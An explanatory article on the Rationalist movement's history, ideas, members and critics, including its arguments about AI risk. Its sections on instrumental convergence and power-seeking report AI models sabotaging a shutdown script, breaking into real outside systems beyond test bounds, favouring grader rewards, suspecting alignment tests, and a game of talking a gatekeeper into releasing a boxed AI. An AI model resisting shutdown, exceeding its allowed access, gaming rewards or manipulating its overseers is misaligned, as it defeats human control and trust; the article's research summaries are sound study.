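# The Rationalist movement: its origins, its members, its part in artificial intelligence, and its critics

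## What the Rationalist movement is

The Rationalist movement is a network of people who try to reason better than people ordinarily do. Many of them believe that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. The movement formed in the 2000s around a handful of blogs. The most important are LessWrong, a forum that the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and Slate Star Codex, which a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander started in 2013 and replaced in 2021 with Astral Codex Ten. The movement's founding text is the Sequences, a collection of essays that Yudkowsky wrote from 2006 to 2009. Much of the movement's activity is offline, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses and workplaces.

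The EA Forum's *Rationality community* page describes the Rationalist movement as a social and intellectual community centred on LessWrong, with an interest in "Bayesian epistemology, cognitive bias, existential risk" and related ideas. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a neighbouring movement.

### A name shared with Descartes

The movement's name is misleading because rationalism has a different meaning in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004) describes philosophical rationalists as claiming that people gain significant concepts and knowledge independently of sense experience. Arithmetic is the usual example, since people can know that one and one make two without checking every pair of apples. Descartes and Leibniz held views of this kind. The movement around LessWrong takes no such position, and its stated creed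 leans towards empiricism. Yudkowsky includes empiricism among his twelve virtues of rationality and warns that nobody can draw a true map of a city by sitting in a bedroom with their eyes closed.

Alexander quoted that line in *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes* (2014), a reply to a blog called Almost Diamonds, whose author had rejected Rationalists for preferring armchair logic to data. The two rationalisms, he wrote, "share a name, nothing more". That distinction doesn't answer the critic's other objections, that Rationalists think without studying and try to get things right by improving one mind at a time, whereas science advances through collaboration. Alexander replied that members bet money on their beliefs and log predictions to learn how often they are wrong. One of them, Gwern, took many substances and analysed their effects on his sleep and mood. This is better evidence than a list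 of virtues, but Alexander called Gwern an extreme case. He partly agreed about individualism, and compared reasoning to a martial art, which people learn from others but must perform alone.

### What members mean by rationality

Yudkowsky gave the standard definitions in a 2009 essay, *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* Epistemic rationality is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs. Instrumental rationality is systematically achieving one's values, whatever they are, and these may include other people's welfare. Someone who badly wants to live but keeps smoking, knowing it will probably kill him, does well by the epistemic standard and poorly by the instrumental one, because his belief is accurate but he doesn't act on it.

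Both definitions leave room for emotion and intuition. Yudkowsky counts hunches and fears as well as stated beliefs, because they too can be accurate or inaccurate. He takes his standard for beliefs from probability theory and his standard for choices from decision theory, but concedes that no one can carry out the full calculations on real problems. He says LessWrong exists because people also need to learn the craft of noticing their own errors.

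Rationalists disagree about whether the craft works. In *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* (2019), Alexander said he was sceptical that it has much practical use for people who are already clever and know their field.

### Bayes' theorem

The word "Bayesian" turns up constantly in Rationalist writing. It refers to a theorem about how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Let H be a hypothesis and E the evidence. P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, called the prior, and P(H|E) is its probability afterwards, called the posterior. Then:

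P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E|H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the chance of seeing it whether the hypothesis is true or false.

Yudkowsky teaches the theorem through a medical puzzle in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*. In the puzzle, 1% of forty-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The test comes back positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. The reader has to work out how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer. According to the studies he cites, most doctors answer between 70% and 80%.

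Counting the women in each group gives the right answer. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. So of the 1,030 women who test positive, 80 have cancer, or 7.8%. The doctors who get this wrong have ignored how rare the disease is. A positive result still raises the probability of cancer almost eightfold, and a second positive from an independent test of the same quality would raise it to about 41%.

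Few Rationalists do this arithmetic in daily life, but they use the theorem to discipline their thinking. They state a belief as a percentage, ask how much likelier the new evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false, and adjust the percentage accordingly. The method's weak point is the prior, the percentage they start with. Medical records provide a prior for breast cancer, but no records provide one for the claim that AI will wipe out humanity. Two careful people who start far apart on that claim can read the same evidence and remain far apart. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that priors are true or false like any other claim and that people can check them against reality, but this is hard to do for an event that could happen only once.

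### Expected value and the largest risks

Rationalists use expected value to turn probabilities into decisions. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the results. Suppose a donor can fund either a clinic that is certain to save 1,000 lives or a research project that lowers by one in a million the chance of a disaster killing all 8 billion people alive. The project's expected saving is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001, or 8,000 lives, which is eight times the clinic's, even though the project will almost certainly make no difference. The margin becomes enormous if the donor also counts the people who would otherwise be born in later centuries.

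The calculation is only as reliable as the small probability in it. If the project lowers the chance by one in a billion, its expected saving is eight lives and the clinic is easily the better choice. Nobody knows how to measure the difference between that probability and the one assumed.

The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, which grants that the danger is severe. According to Riley Harris's summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, reducing the risk of extinction is then important but not overwhelmingly so, and the case for it is stronger when the risk is lower. A lower risk gives humanity a longer expected future, so avoiding extinction now saves more. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction and humanity survives this one, it can expect to last about five centuries in all, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains a twentieth of a century.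 If the risk is 1% per century, humanity can expect a hundred centuries, and the same cut gains a whole century. This calculation assumes that the risk never changes. People who expect the danger to pass once someone has built advanced AI safely can reject that assumption, and the dispute is then about whether their prediction is right.

Three terms recur in these arguments. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity intend. It is difficult partly because engineers train systems on measurable stand-ins for what they want, and a system may learn to pursue the stand-in instead. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed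 one person in ten would not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild.

The movement's central worry is that an unaligned superintelligence would be an existential risk. In the movement's expected-value reasoning, even a modest chance of this outweighs most other causes.

### Neighbouring movements

Effective altruism (EA) is the movement closest to Rationalism. Its members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and their causes include both malaria nets and AI research. *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, a 2025 essay, is by someone who found both movements around 2011. The writer went to LessWrong meetups because it was fun to toss ideas around, and hosted EA meetups to strengthen a movement that was saving lives. The essay reports that a quarter of respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey called themselves effective altruists,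 and that 7% of respondents to that year's EA survey had first learned of EA through LessWrong. Most people who identify with one movement do not identify with the other. Rationalists accuse EAs of caring too much about respectability, and EAs accuse Rationalists of navel-gazing and of tolerating repulsive ideas.

Transhumanists want to use technology to improve the human body and mind and to extend life. Many Rationalists share this goal, but Alexander pointed out in his 2016 essay *The Ideology Is Not The Movement* that many do not, and that many transhumanists have nothing to do with LessWrong.

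AI safety is now a line of work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sampled safety research from a long list of organisations, including Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, university centres and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Many people could work in the field without ever having attended a Rationalist meetup, though the list doesn't show how many have. Other observers stress how much of the older social world remains. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a 2024 ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues found a close-knit community rooted in effective altruism, with its own jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further. Following the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, it argues that AI safety rests on a bundle of seven overlapping ideologies, including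 Rationalism and effective altruism.

Post-rationalists are people from the movement, or from EA, who grew disillusioned. They also call their scene TPOT, for "this part of Twitter". Tara Isabella Burton profiled them in *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023) and found people taking up meditation, Tarot and religious ritual because a life organised around measurable goals had left out beauty and meaning. A participant in *Postrationality, An Oral History* complained that Rationalists were not achieving their own goals, since reasoning something out on paper is much easier than living it. Many post-rationalists kept the movement's jargon, its taste for forbidden topics and their friends in it.

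### Who counts

People disagree about who counts as a Rationalist because they use different criteria. In 2016, Alexander defined Rationalists socially, as people who met through LessWrong and now befriend, employ and date one another. He described them as a tribe that began with people of similar temperament, gathered around a shared interest and then developed its own culture. He joked that the one belief uniting them was that Yudkowsky is "the rightful caliph". A community wiki page on the Alignment Forum, last properly edited in 2017, collects rival definitions. One is based on belief and lists materialism, utilitarianism and transhumanism among the typical positions. Another is based largely on which blogs a person reads.

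A programmer in Berkeley might write for LessWrong and live with three other people who do. She would be a Rationalist by Alexander's test even if she thought the fear of AI was overblown, though perhaps not by a strict test of belief. A nurse who has never opened LessWrong and gives a tenth of her salary to the charities that EA researchers recommend is an effective altruist but not a Rationalist. An engineer who came to AI safety through a doctorate in machine learning, and tests models for a government institute, isn't necessarily either.

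It is hard to say whether regular readers of Slate Star Codex count as Rationalists. Only 13% of the blog's commenters identified as Rationalists in the survey that Alexander cited in 2019, and almost none of the Rationalists he knew in person commented there. He compared the blog to a church picnic, open to anyone, rather than a monastery. Some readers call themselves "rationalist-adjacent", a label for people who enjoy the parties and the posts but agree with little of the doctrine. A critic of "the Rationalists" who collects ugly remarks from a comment section is therefore describing a different population from one who interviews the residents of group houses.

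### Three claims about radicalisation

Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold extreme views or, as a separate step, to act violently on them. Critics accuse the movement of it on several grounds. Some argue that its tolerance for taboo debate led readers towards neoreaction, an anti-democratic current of the online right, and towards claims about race and intelligence. Others point to abuse and to high-control groups, which exert harmful control over their members' beliefs, relationships and daily lives. Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Critics also cite six deaths linked to a splinter circle that the press calls the Zizians, a name the people concerned reject. Gebru and Torres trace the movement's ideas to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by selective breeding. Some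 critics also fear that people who expect AI to kill everyone will feel entitled to attack those who build it.

These arguments often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that members hold extreme views, that the movement's ideas cause extreme views, and that the ideas cause violence. Testing the first claim requires counting the members who hold extreme views and comparing the result with similar people outside the movement.

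A forum that permits every argument will attract people who already held unpopular views, so it is harder to establish whether the ideas cause such views. In *A grand anticlimax* (2021), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took the thesis of a New York Times article on Slate Star Codex to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He accepted this only in the sense that if you teach people to think for themselves, some of them will think bad things, a risk he considered worth taking. That defence would apply to any education, and it leaves open whether Rationalist habits of thought carry more of the risk than others.

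McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, separate radicalisation of opinion from radicalisation of action. They describe two pyramids, one ranking people by how extreme their ideas are and the other by what they do, from nothing through legal activism to terrorism. A person can hold extreme ideas and do nothing about them. So a critic who finds LessWrong essays in an attacker's reading has a lead, but to show that the essays caused the attack, the critic would also have to explain why this reader acted when thousands of others read the same essays and hurt no one.

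## From a plan to build AI to a school of reasoning, 1996–2009

The Rationalists' concern with AI is older than their interest in rationality. At seventeen, Yudkowsky began urging people to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, and he assumed it would be good. By his own account, he realized around 2002 that the machine he had planned would have wiped out humanity. He blamed the mistake on bad reasoning, and from 2006 he wrote hundreds of essays on how to reason better.

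### The Extropians

Yudkowsky found his first audience on a mailing list that the Extropy Institute ran in the 1990s. The Extropians were transhumanists who prized rational argument. Gebru and Torres link them to eugenics. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the mailing list's notable members included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks.

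One of their favourite topics was the Singularity. The LessWrong wiki's page on the *Singularity* distinguishes three meanings of the word. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil it meant accelerating technological change, and for the novelist Vernor Vinge it meant a point beyond which people cannot predict the future, because minds smarter than theirs will be shaping it. The third meaning is the "intelligence explosion" described by the statistician I. J. Good, in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still.

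Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring Into The Singularity* illustrated the idea with a calculation. It assumes that computers double in speed every two years while humans design them. Once AIs do the designing, each doubling also halves the time to the next. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed becomes infinite after four years, unless physical limits prevent it. He announced the essay to the Extropians in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), which also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

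Two weeks later another member asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure of all this. He argued in his reply, *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), that superintelligences would be ethical. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, as when someone crosses a room to get a tissue. A sufficiently intelligent mind would question every goal it had, including those its makers had built in, and would look for one that justified itself. If such a goal existed, it would hold for every mind, so a superintelligence would find it and act on it. If none existed, he wrote, ethically speaking he didn't care whether humans "get ground up for spare atoms".

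Yudkowsky wanted action more than debate, and in 1999 he started a restricted mailing list for people working to bring about the Singularity. Its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), ruled out discussion of ethics and of whether the future was desirable, and relaxed the entry standards for millionaires. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that a self-improving "seed AI" had to be built before nanotechnology, which he thought was the invention most likely to destroy humanity. The deadline was ideally 2005 and no later than 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* also called on supporters to oppose the regulation of AI, and to evade the regulations if they passed.

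A second list, SL4, opened in February 2000. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the top of Yudkowsky's scale for ranking future technologies by how much they disturb people. In October 2000, Yudkowsky explained that the scale measured what a person could take in stride, rather than what they had heard of. SL4 was for people who were no longer shocked by talk of superintelligence.

### An institute without any code

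In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute, which later became MIRI, told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It now campaigns to stop others from building self-improving AI.

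"Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that wants to help people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design one and analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. When Wired covered the project that April, some Extropians were unimpressed. Eugene Leitl said he would wait for running code, and Adrian Tymes (2001) agreed. Yudkowsky complained in an email to the Wired reporter, Declan McCullagh (2001), that the institute had never claimed to have any code and was begging for money to start writing some. The institute began work on a programming language called Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

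### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky described his conversion in a run of essays in September 2008. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) reconstructs an argument he had made in 1997. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome has a value of zero, so building a superintelligence is no better or worse than not building one. The expected gain from building it is therefore:

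p × (gain if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term vanishes, so he could act as if life certainly had a meaning. Humans had failed for 2,500 years to discover that meaning, but a superintelligence might succeed, so people ought to build one.

The algebra is sound, but the argument rests on the unstated and mistaken assumption that a superintelligence would value the same things as humans and feel bound to pursue them. In 2008 he wrote that he had treated "should" as a force that would compel any mind that understood it. He had also searched much harder for flaws in his opponents' arguments than in his own.

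*My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) explains how Yudkowsky came to abandon the assumption. He had been thinking about two things that produce complicated designs, natural selection and human intelligence. He then tried to write a science fiction story about a third, a physical device with no mind or wants that forces a chosen outcome. Comparing the three led him to the general idea of an optimisation process, which narrows the future to a small range of possibilities. An AI of this kind needs a model that connects actions with outcomes and a function that scores the outcomes. Given a different function, it would steer towards a different future just as competently. Nothing in how it works makes it look for the true meaning of life. He concluded that his 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

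*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates this realisation to late 2002. Yudkowsky had previously accepted that an AI project might fail, but only as a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt accepts that cars crash. He now saw that a careful team with good intentions could still kill everyone, because effort doesn't guarantee safety. He decided to stop and to say that he didn't know how to build an AI safely, and he lost status among researchers who respected only people with code or funding.

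Memoirs of this kind tend to tidy things up. Yudkowsky admits that he can't remember the order of events and that people who were there have already corrected him once. But the emails of 1996 and *Creating Friendly AI* show that he held the views he later renounced and that he was worrying about safety before 2002, so the change was more gradual than a single awakening. It is also fair to ask why anyone should trust his second theory after he was so confident in the first. A reader named Cormac asked him under the 2008 essay how far his "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking.

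Another commenter, whom a reply addresses as Shane Legg, objected to the new strategy. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, thought that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful team would come second. AI companies still use both arguments to defend working on the most advanced models.

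### Why he wrote about bias

Yudkowsky now believed that AI was dangerous by default, but had trouble convincing others. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an early member of SL4, describes long arguments there about whether advanced AI would be safe. Yudkowsky persuaded the writer, but most members couldn't help with the problem. The memoir suggests that they were clever enough but "just didn't know how to think very good". Yudkowsky became so frustrated with the writer's attempts at Bayesian reasoning that he wrote his guide to Bayes' theorem.

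Yudkowsky had two reasons to teach reasoning. The first was to persuade people about AI. They can't check the argument against experience, and they easily fall back on films or on what they would like to be true. The second was to recruit programmers. In April 2003 he wrote on the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed brilliant ones and that he planned a book on rationality to attract them. This gives critics some grounds for treating the movement's lessons in clear thinking as a way to draw people into AI safety. Yudkowsky gives a more personal account in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, where he calls his posts the letter he wished he could have written to his younger self.

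### Overcoming Bias and the Sequences

The letter appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006 with sponsorship from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, was its other main writer. He was well known for proposing prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He often argued that people hold opinions to look good rather than to be right, and his posts on AI were more sceptical than Yudkowsky's. When Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong in 2009, Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

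Yudkowsky's posts make up the Sequences. The edition that MIRI published in 2015 contains more than 300 of them, on subjects from cognitive bias and evolution to quantum physics and the foundations of morality. Their recurring lesson is that a belief is a map of the world, and is useful only if what it shows depends at least partly on what the world is like.

*Making Beliefs Pay Rent* (2007) turns this into a test. Two people argue over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest. One takes "sound" to mean vibrations in the air, and the other takes it to mean an experience in somebody's head. Both expect a recorder left in the forest to pick up the same thing, so they have no disagreement about the forest. Yudkowsky advises readers to ask what each of their beliefs leads them to expect, and to discard the ones that lead them to expect nothing.

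In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer to sell it. The arguer first writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, and then fills the page with every favourable sign he can find. Each sign may be genuine, but he wrote the conclusion before he looked at any of them, so his arguments can't make it more likely to be true. An honest investigator records the signs first and then writes the conclusion they support. Yudkowsky argues that people who think they are weighing evidence are often defending a conclusion they have already chosen, as he had done in 1997.

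Few of the ideas were new. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman had documented the biases, and philosophers had long asked what would count as evidence for a claim. In *Rat Traps*, a critical essay in the magazine Asterisk, Sheon Han credits Yudkowsky with leading ordinary internet users through difficult material one step at a time. Han also finds that Yudkowsky sometimes reworks ideas others had already developed, and that his habit of reasoning aloud leads to condescension and insularity. Although the Sequences taught readers to doubt their conclusions, Yudkowsky was already sure of his largest one, that AI was likely to be fatal.

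### The premise that intelligence can improve itself

The argument for that conclusion has four premises, which Bostrom later developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The first comes from Good. In Yudkowsky's summary, a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself to become smarter, then use its new ability to do so again.

Whether this produces an explosion depends on the returns. Suppose one unit of improvement enables an AI to find k further units. The total gain is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is less than one. The total is twice the original gain when k is 0.5 and ten times the original gain when k is 0.9. If k is one or more, improvement continues until something outside the process stops it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that both sides write down their curves for return on investment, so that they could test the curves against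 history and rule some out.

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig object that some problems may be too hard for any algorithm to solve efficiently, however clever its designer. A more practical objection is that AI research needs experiments, which take chips and time.

Evidence from 2026 that AI can improve itself is mixed. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied OpenAI's records of its base models' error in predicting unseen text. It calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that this error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Self-improvement would have this effect, but human researchers with better ideas could have caused it too. The research group Epoch AI tested AI's ability to do such research more directly in *Can AI automate AI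 R&D yet?* (October 2026), by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

### The premise that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal

Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis in 2012, after the mathematical term for directions at right angles, because a mind's level of intelligence does not determine its goals. A superintelligence could spend its whole existence making paperclips, even if it understood that humans think this is wrong.

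In 1996, the young Yudkowsky made one of the main objections to the thesis, that a mind clever enough to examine its goals would discover the right ones. Some philosophers who believe in objective moral truths find a version of this plausible. The objection requires both that moral truths exist and that knowing them moves every possible mind to act, which is harder to establish. A better criticism is that the thesis proves little, since a superintelligence with terrible goals could be possible without anyone's training methods producing one.

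In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested how goals change in training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the program grading its work would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. Further training did not by itself draw the model towards what people wanted, contrary to what the 1996 argument would suggest, although o3 is far from a superintelligence.

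### The premise that most goals give reasons to seek power

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with different goals would all have a reason to gain resources and resist shutdown, even if nobody gave them a survival instinct. More computers would help an AI prove a theorem, cure cancer or make paperclips, and it could not finish any of these tasks if someone switched it off. Bostrom named this argument instrumental convergence.

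The argument is strongest for an AI that pursues an outcome without limit. A system that completes a modest task and stops has much less to gain from seizing a data centre. People also suggested keeping a dangerous AI on an isolated computer. Yudkowsky responded with a game in which he played the AI and tried, by text alone, to talk a volunteer gatekeeper into releasing him. He won both games in 2002. As he recounted in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), he then played three more for money, won the first, lost the next two and stopped. He never published the conversations, and five games are a small sample, but the games showed that a gatekeeper can give in.

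In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down while it worked on maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with clearer instructions that shutdown took priority over the problems, and the sabotage disappeared, which suggests that the model was confused about its orders rather than protecting itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) is more troubling. It describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems after their operators had told them that they were in a simulation. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and continued with their tasks. This fits the prediction that an AI will take whatever access helps it finish a job, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and the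 models had been assigned to hack something.

### The premise that human values are a small target

If an AI's goals could be almost anything, most possible goals would leave out things that humans need. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky compares developers who trust to luck to people buying a lottery ticket. He had illustrated the difficulty a year earlier in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he has a machine that brings about any outcome he specifies. When he asks for her to be far from the building, the gas main explodes and throws her body clear. He can add that she must be alive and uninjured, but he has still left out a great many other things he cares about.

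Modern AI has weakened this illustration. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, and any leading model would infer that the man wanted his mother rescued. Defenders of the premise reply that the difficulty is making a superintelligence act on human wishes, and that they never doubted it would understand them.

Developers have had some success in changing models' behaviour. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Anthropic's new model used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Such quick progress suggests that safe behaviour is easier to achieve than Yudkowsky supposed. But the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases,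 a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, so the 3.1% figure is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson mainly disputed how fast and how concentrated the change would be. He had been arguing about this on the Extropians list for years. In September 1998, he and Hal Finney, a programmer, discussed whether economic growth was the right measure of a Singularity. Finney thought that ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them.

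The full debate took place on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI later published it as a book credited to Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson opened by asking whether readers would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company that claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon take over one industry after another. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had a similar plan in the 1960s and built excellent tools, but other people copied them.

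Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow many times faster, and AI might do so again, perhaps doubling output every few weeks. But innovators trade with one another and their ideas leak, so growth would be spread over many firms. He thought intelligence consists largely of accumulated knowledge, which no single project could gather. He also thought the first human-level machines might be emulations, detailed computer copies of human brains.

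Yudkowsky answered that trade between companies was the wrong comparison, because no company had ever been able to redesign the brains of its staff. He argued that human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees, yet humans run the planet, so a modest improvement in design could have enormous effects. An AI that made such improvements to itself might go from a small project to world dominance in weeks or even hours. If he was right, the first AI's goals would decide the future, and its makers would have only one chance to get them right. Hanson expected many AIs, with laws and competition to restrain them and time to correct mistakes.

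So far the industry looks more like Hanson's forecast. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have leading models, and Chinese companies, some months behind, release models that anyone can download. Frontier training takes vast data centres, which rules out the small team with a brilliant insight that Yudkowsky imagined. But Hanson's emulations have not arrived. His view of intelligence as a slow accumulation of separate pieces of knowledge has also held up badly, since a single general model can now write software, prove theorems and design proteins.

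The gap between firms may also be larger than it looks from outside. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Yudkowsky expected the leap to begin when AI took over improving AI, and Epoch's test suggests that models could not yet do this unaided in October 2026. The evidence favoring Hanson so far therefore comes from the period in which the two men's predictions differ least.

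## LessWrong becomes a community, 2009–2018

LessWrong opened in February 2009, soon after Hanson and Yudkowsky finished their debate. Within four years some of its readers were sharing houses in Berkeley, dating one another and taking four-day courses in rationality. Most readers did none of these things and knew the movement only through the website.

### A forum that keeps score

According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky was making too little progress on AI safety and planned to teach rationality until LessWrong had a lasting culture that could find and train researchers without him while he did his own work. He seeded the site with his essays from Overcoming Bias and recruited some of its first users from SL4.

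The software resembled Reddit's. Members voted posts and comments up or down, which helped decide what other people saw, and the votes on everything a member had written added up to a score called karma. Voting was meant to reward good reasoning, but readers tend to approve of what they already believe. The present site partly separates approval from agreement by letting members vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether it is right. It also gives more weight to votes from members with high karma, so established members have more say than newcomers over what everyone reads.

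Few readers wrote much, even when the site was busiest. Of the 1,636 people who answered its 2013 survey, 49% had never posted or commented, and the median karma score was zero.

### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

The site's best advertisement was Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. In his version, Harry's aunt marries an Oxford professor, and Harry grows up reading science books and arrives at Hogwarts intending to test magic by experiment.

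The book teaches the same lessons as the Sequences. On the train to school, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a secret rule, and lets her test other sets of three. She tries sets that fit her guess, hears "yes" each time and then announces the wrong rule. The real rule is that the numbers must be in increasing order, and she could have discovered her mistake by testing a set she expected to fail. Psychologists have used this puzzle since 1960 to show that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

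In the 2013 survey, 400 people, or 24%, said the novel had led them to LessWrong, more than any other route. Links from other blogs brought 373, and 285 had been reading since the Overcoming Bias days. More than half of all respondents had read every chapter published by then. The survey doesn't show how persuasive the book was, because it missed anyone who followed a link from the novel, disliked the site and left.

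### Meetups, shared houses and polyamory

Readers in many cities began holding meetups. By 2013, 29% of survey respondents had attended at least one, and 10% went regularly. Six percent said they saw other members in person "all the time".

Many of the most committed members moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where MIRI had its office. They often rented large houses together in and around Berkeley, which saved money in one of the most expensive parts of America and gave newcomers a group of friends when they arrived. But a housemate could also be a colleague and a partner, so someone could lose their home, job and social life over one quarrel. Some people who had worked at or around MIRI and CFAR later published accounts of harm.

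Polyamory, having several romantic relationships at once with everyone's knowledge, became one of the scene's best-known customs. It suited people who liked to ask whether social rules had good reasons behind them, but it was less common than outsiders tend to assume. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, 14% preferred polyamory, 51% preferred monogamy and most of the rest had no preference. About 6% had more than one partner. The survey covered readers all over the world, so polyamory may have been much more common in the Berkeley houses.

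### What CFAR taught

Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012 as an offshoot of MIRI. Reading about a bias does not stop people from having it, so CFAR taught habits that participants practised on problems from their own lives. It held about 60 workshops before early 2020.

One exercise was the trigger-action plan, which ties a new habit to an event that is bound to happen. Suppose a woman keeps forgetting to take her medicine. She chooses an action small enough to do at once, such as swallowing the pill, and a trigger she can't miss, such as pressing the switch on the kettle rather than the vague "in the morning". She then repeatedly pictures herself pressing the switch and reaching for the pills, until the first reminds her of the second. Psychologists had already studied the method under the name "implementation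 intentions". Dan Keys of CFAR noted in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that earlier research had found it less helpful for people who feel that others expect perfection of them.

Another exercise was murphyjitsu, named after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. For example, a student who plans to finish an essay by Friday imagines that Friday has come and the essay isn't done. If he isn't very surprised, he asks himself what probably went wrong. Perhaps friends came round on Thursday evening. He changes the plan, say by working in the library that evening, and imagines failing again. He repeats this until failure would shock him. The exercise uses what the student already knew about himself but had left out of his plan.

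CFAR also told participants to spend five timed minutes trying to solve any important problem they noticed. Jennifer Kahn, who attended a workshop for The New York Times Magazine, found that the techniques helped her change her habits, but she disliked the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy.

In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on improving the thinking of people who work on AI risk. This brought it back to the purpose Yudkowsky had for LessWrong. It also made it more important to know whether the training worked, since CFAR now hoped that better thinking would help save the world.

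### Whether the training works

CFAR's best-known evidence is the follow-up study by Keys, which covered workshops from February 2014 to April 2015. Before their workshop, 196 people filled in a survey about their lives, and 135 of them filled in another about a year later. Keys reported each change as an effect size, d, measured in standard deviations. With a d of 0.3, an average participant would move from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the original group.

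Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly, far more than chance would produce. Happiness rose by 0.19 and satisfaction with work by 0.36. The largest gain, 0.45, was in how participants planned and carried out projects. They also said they found a helpful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. But their incomes, working hours and satisfaction with their friendships did not change.

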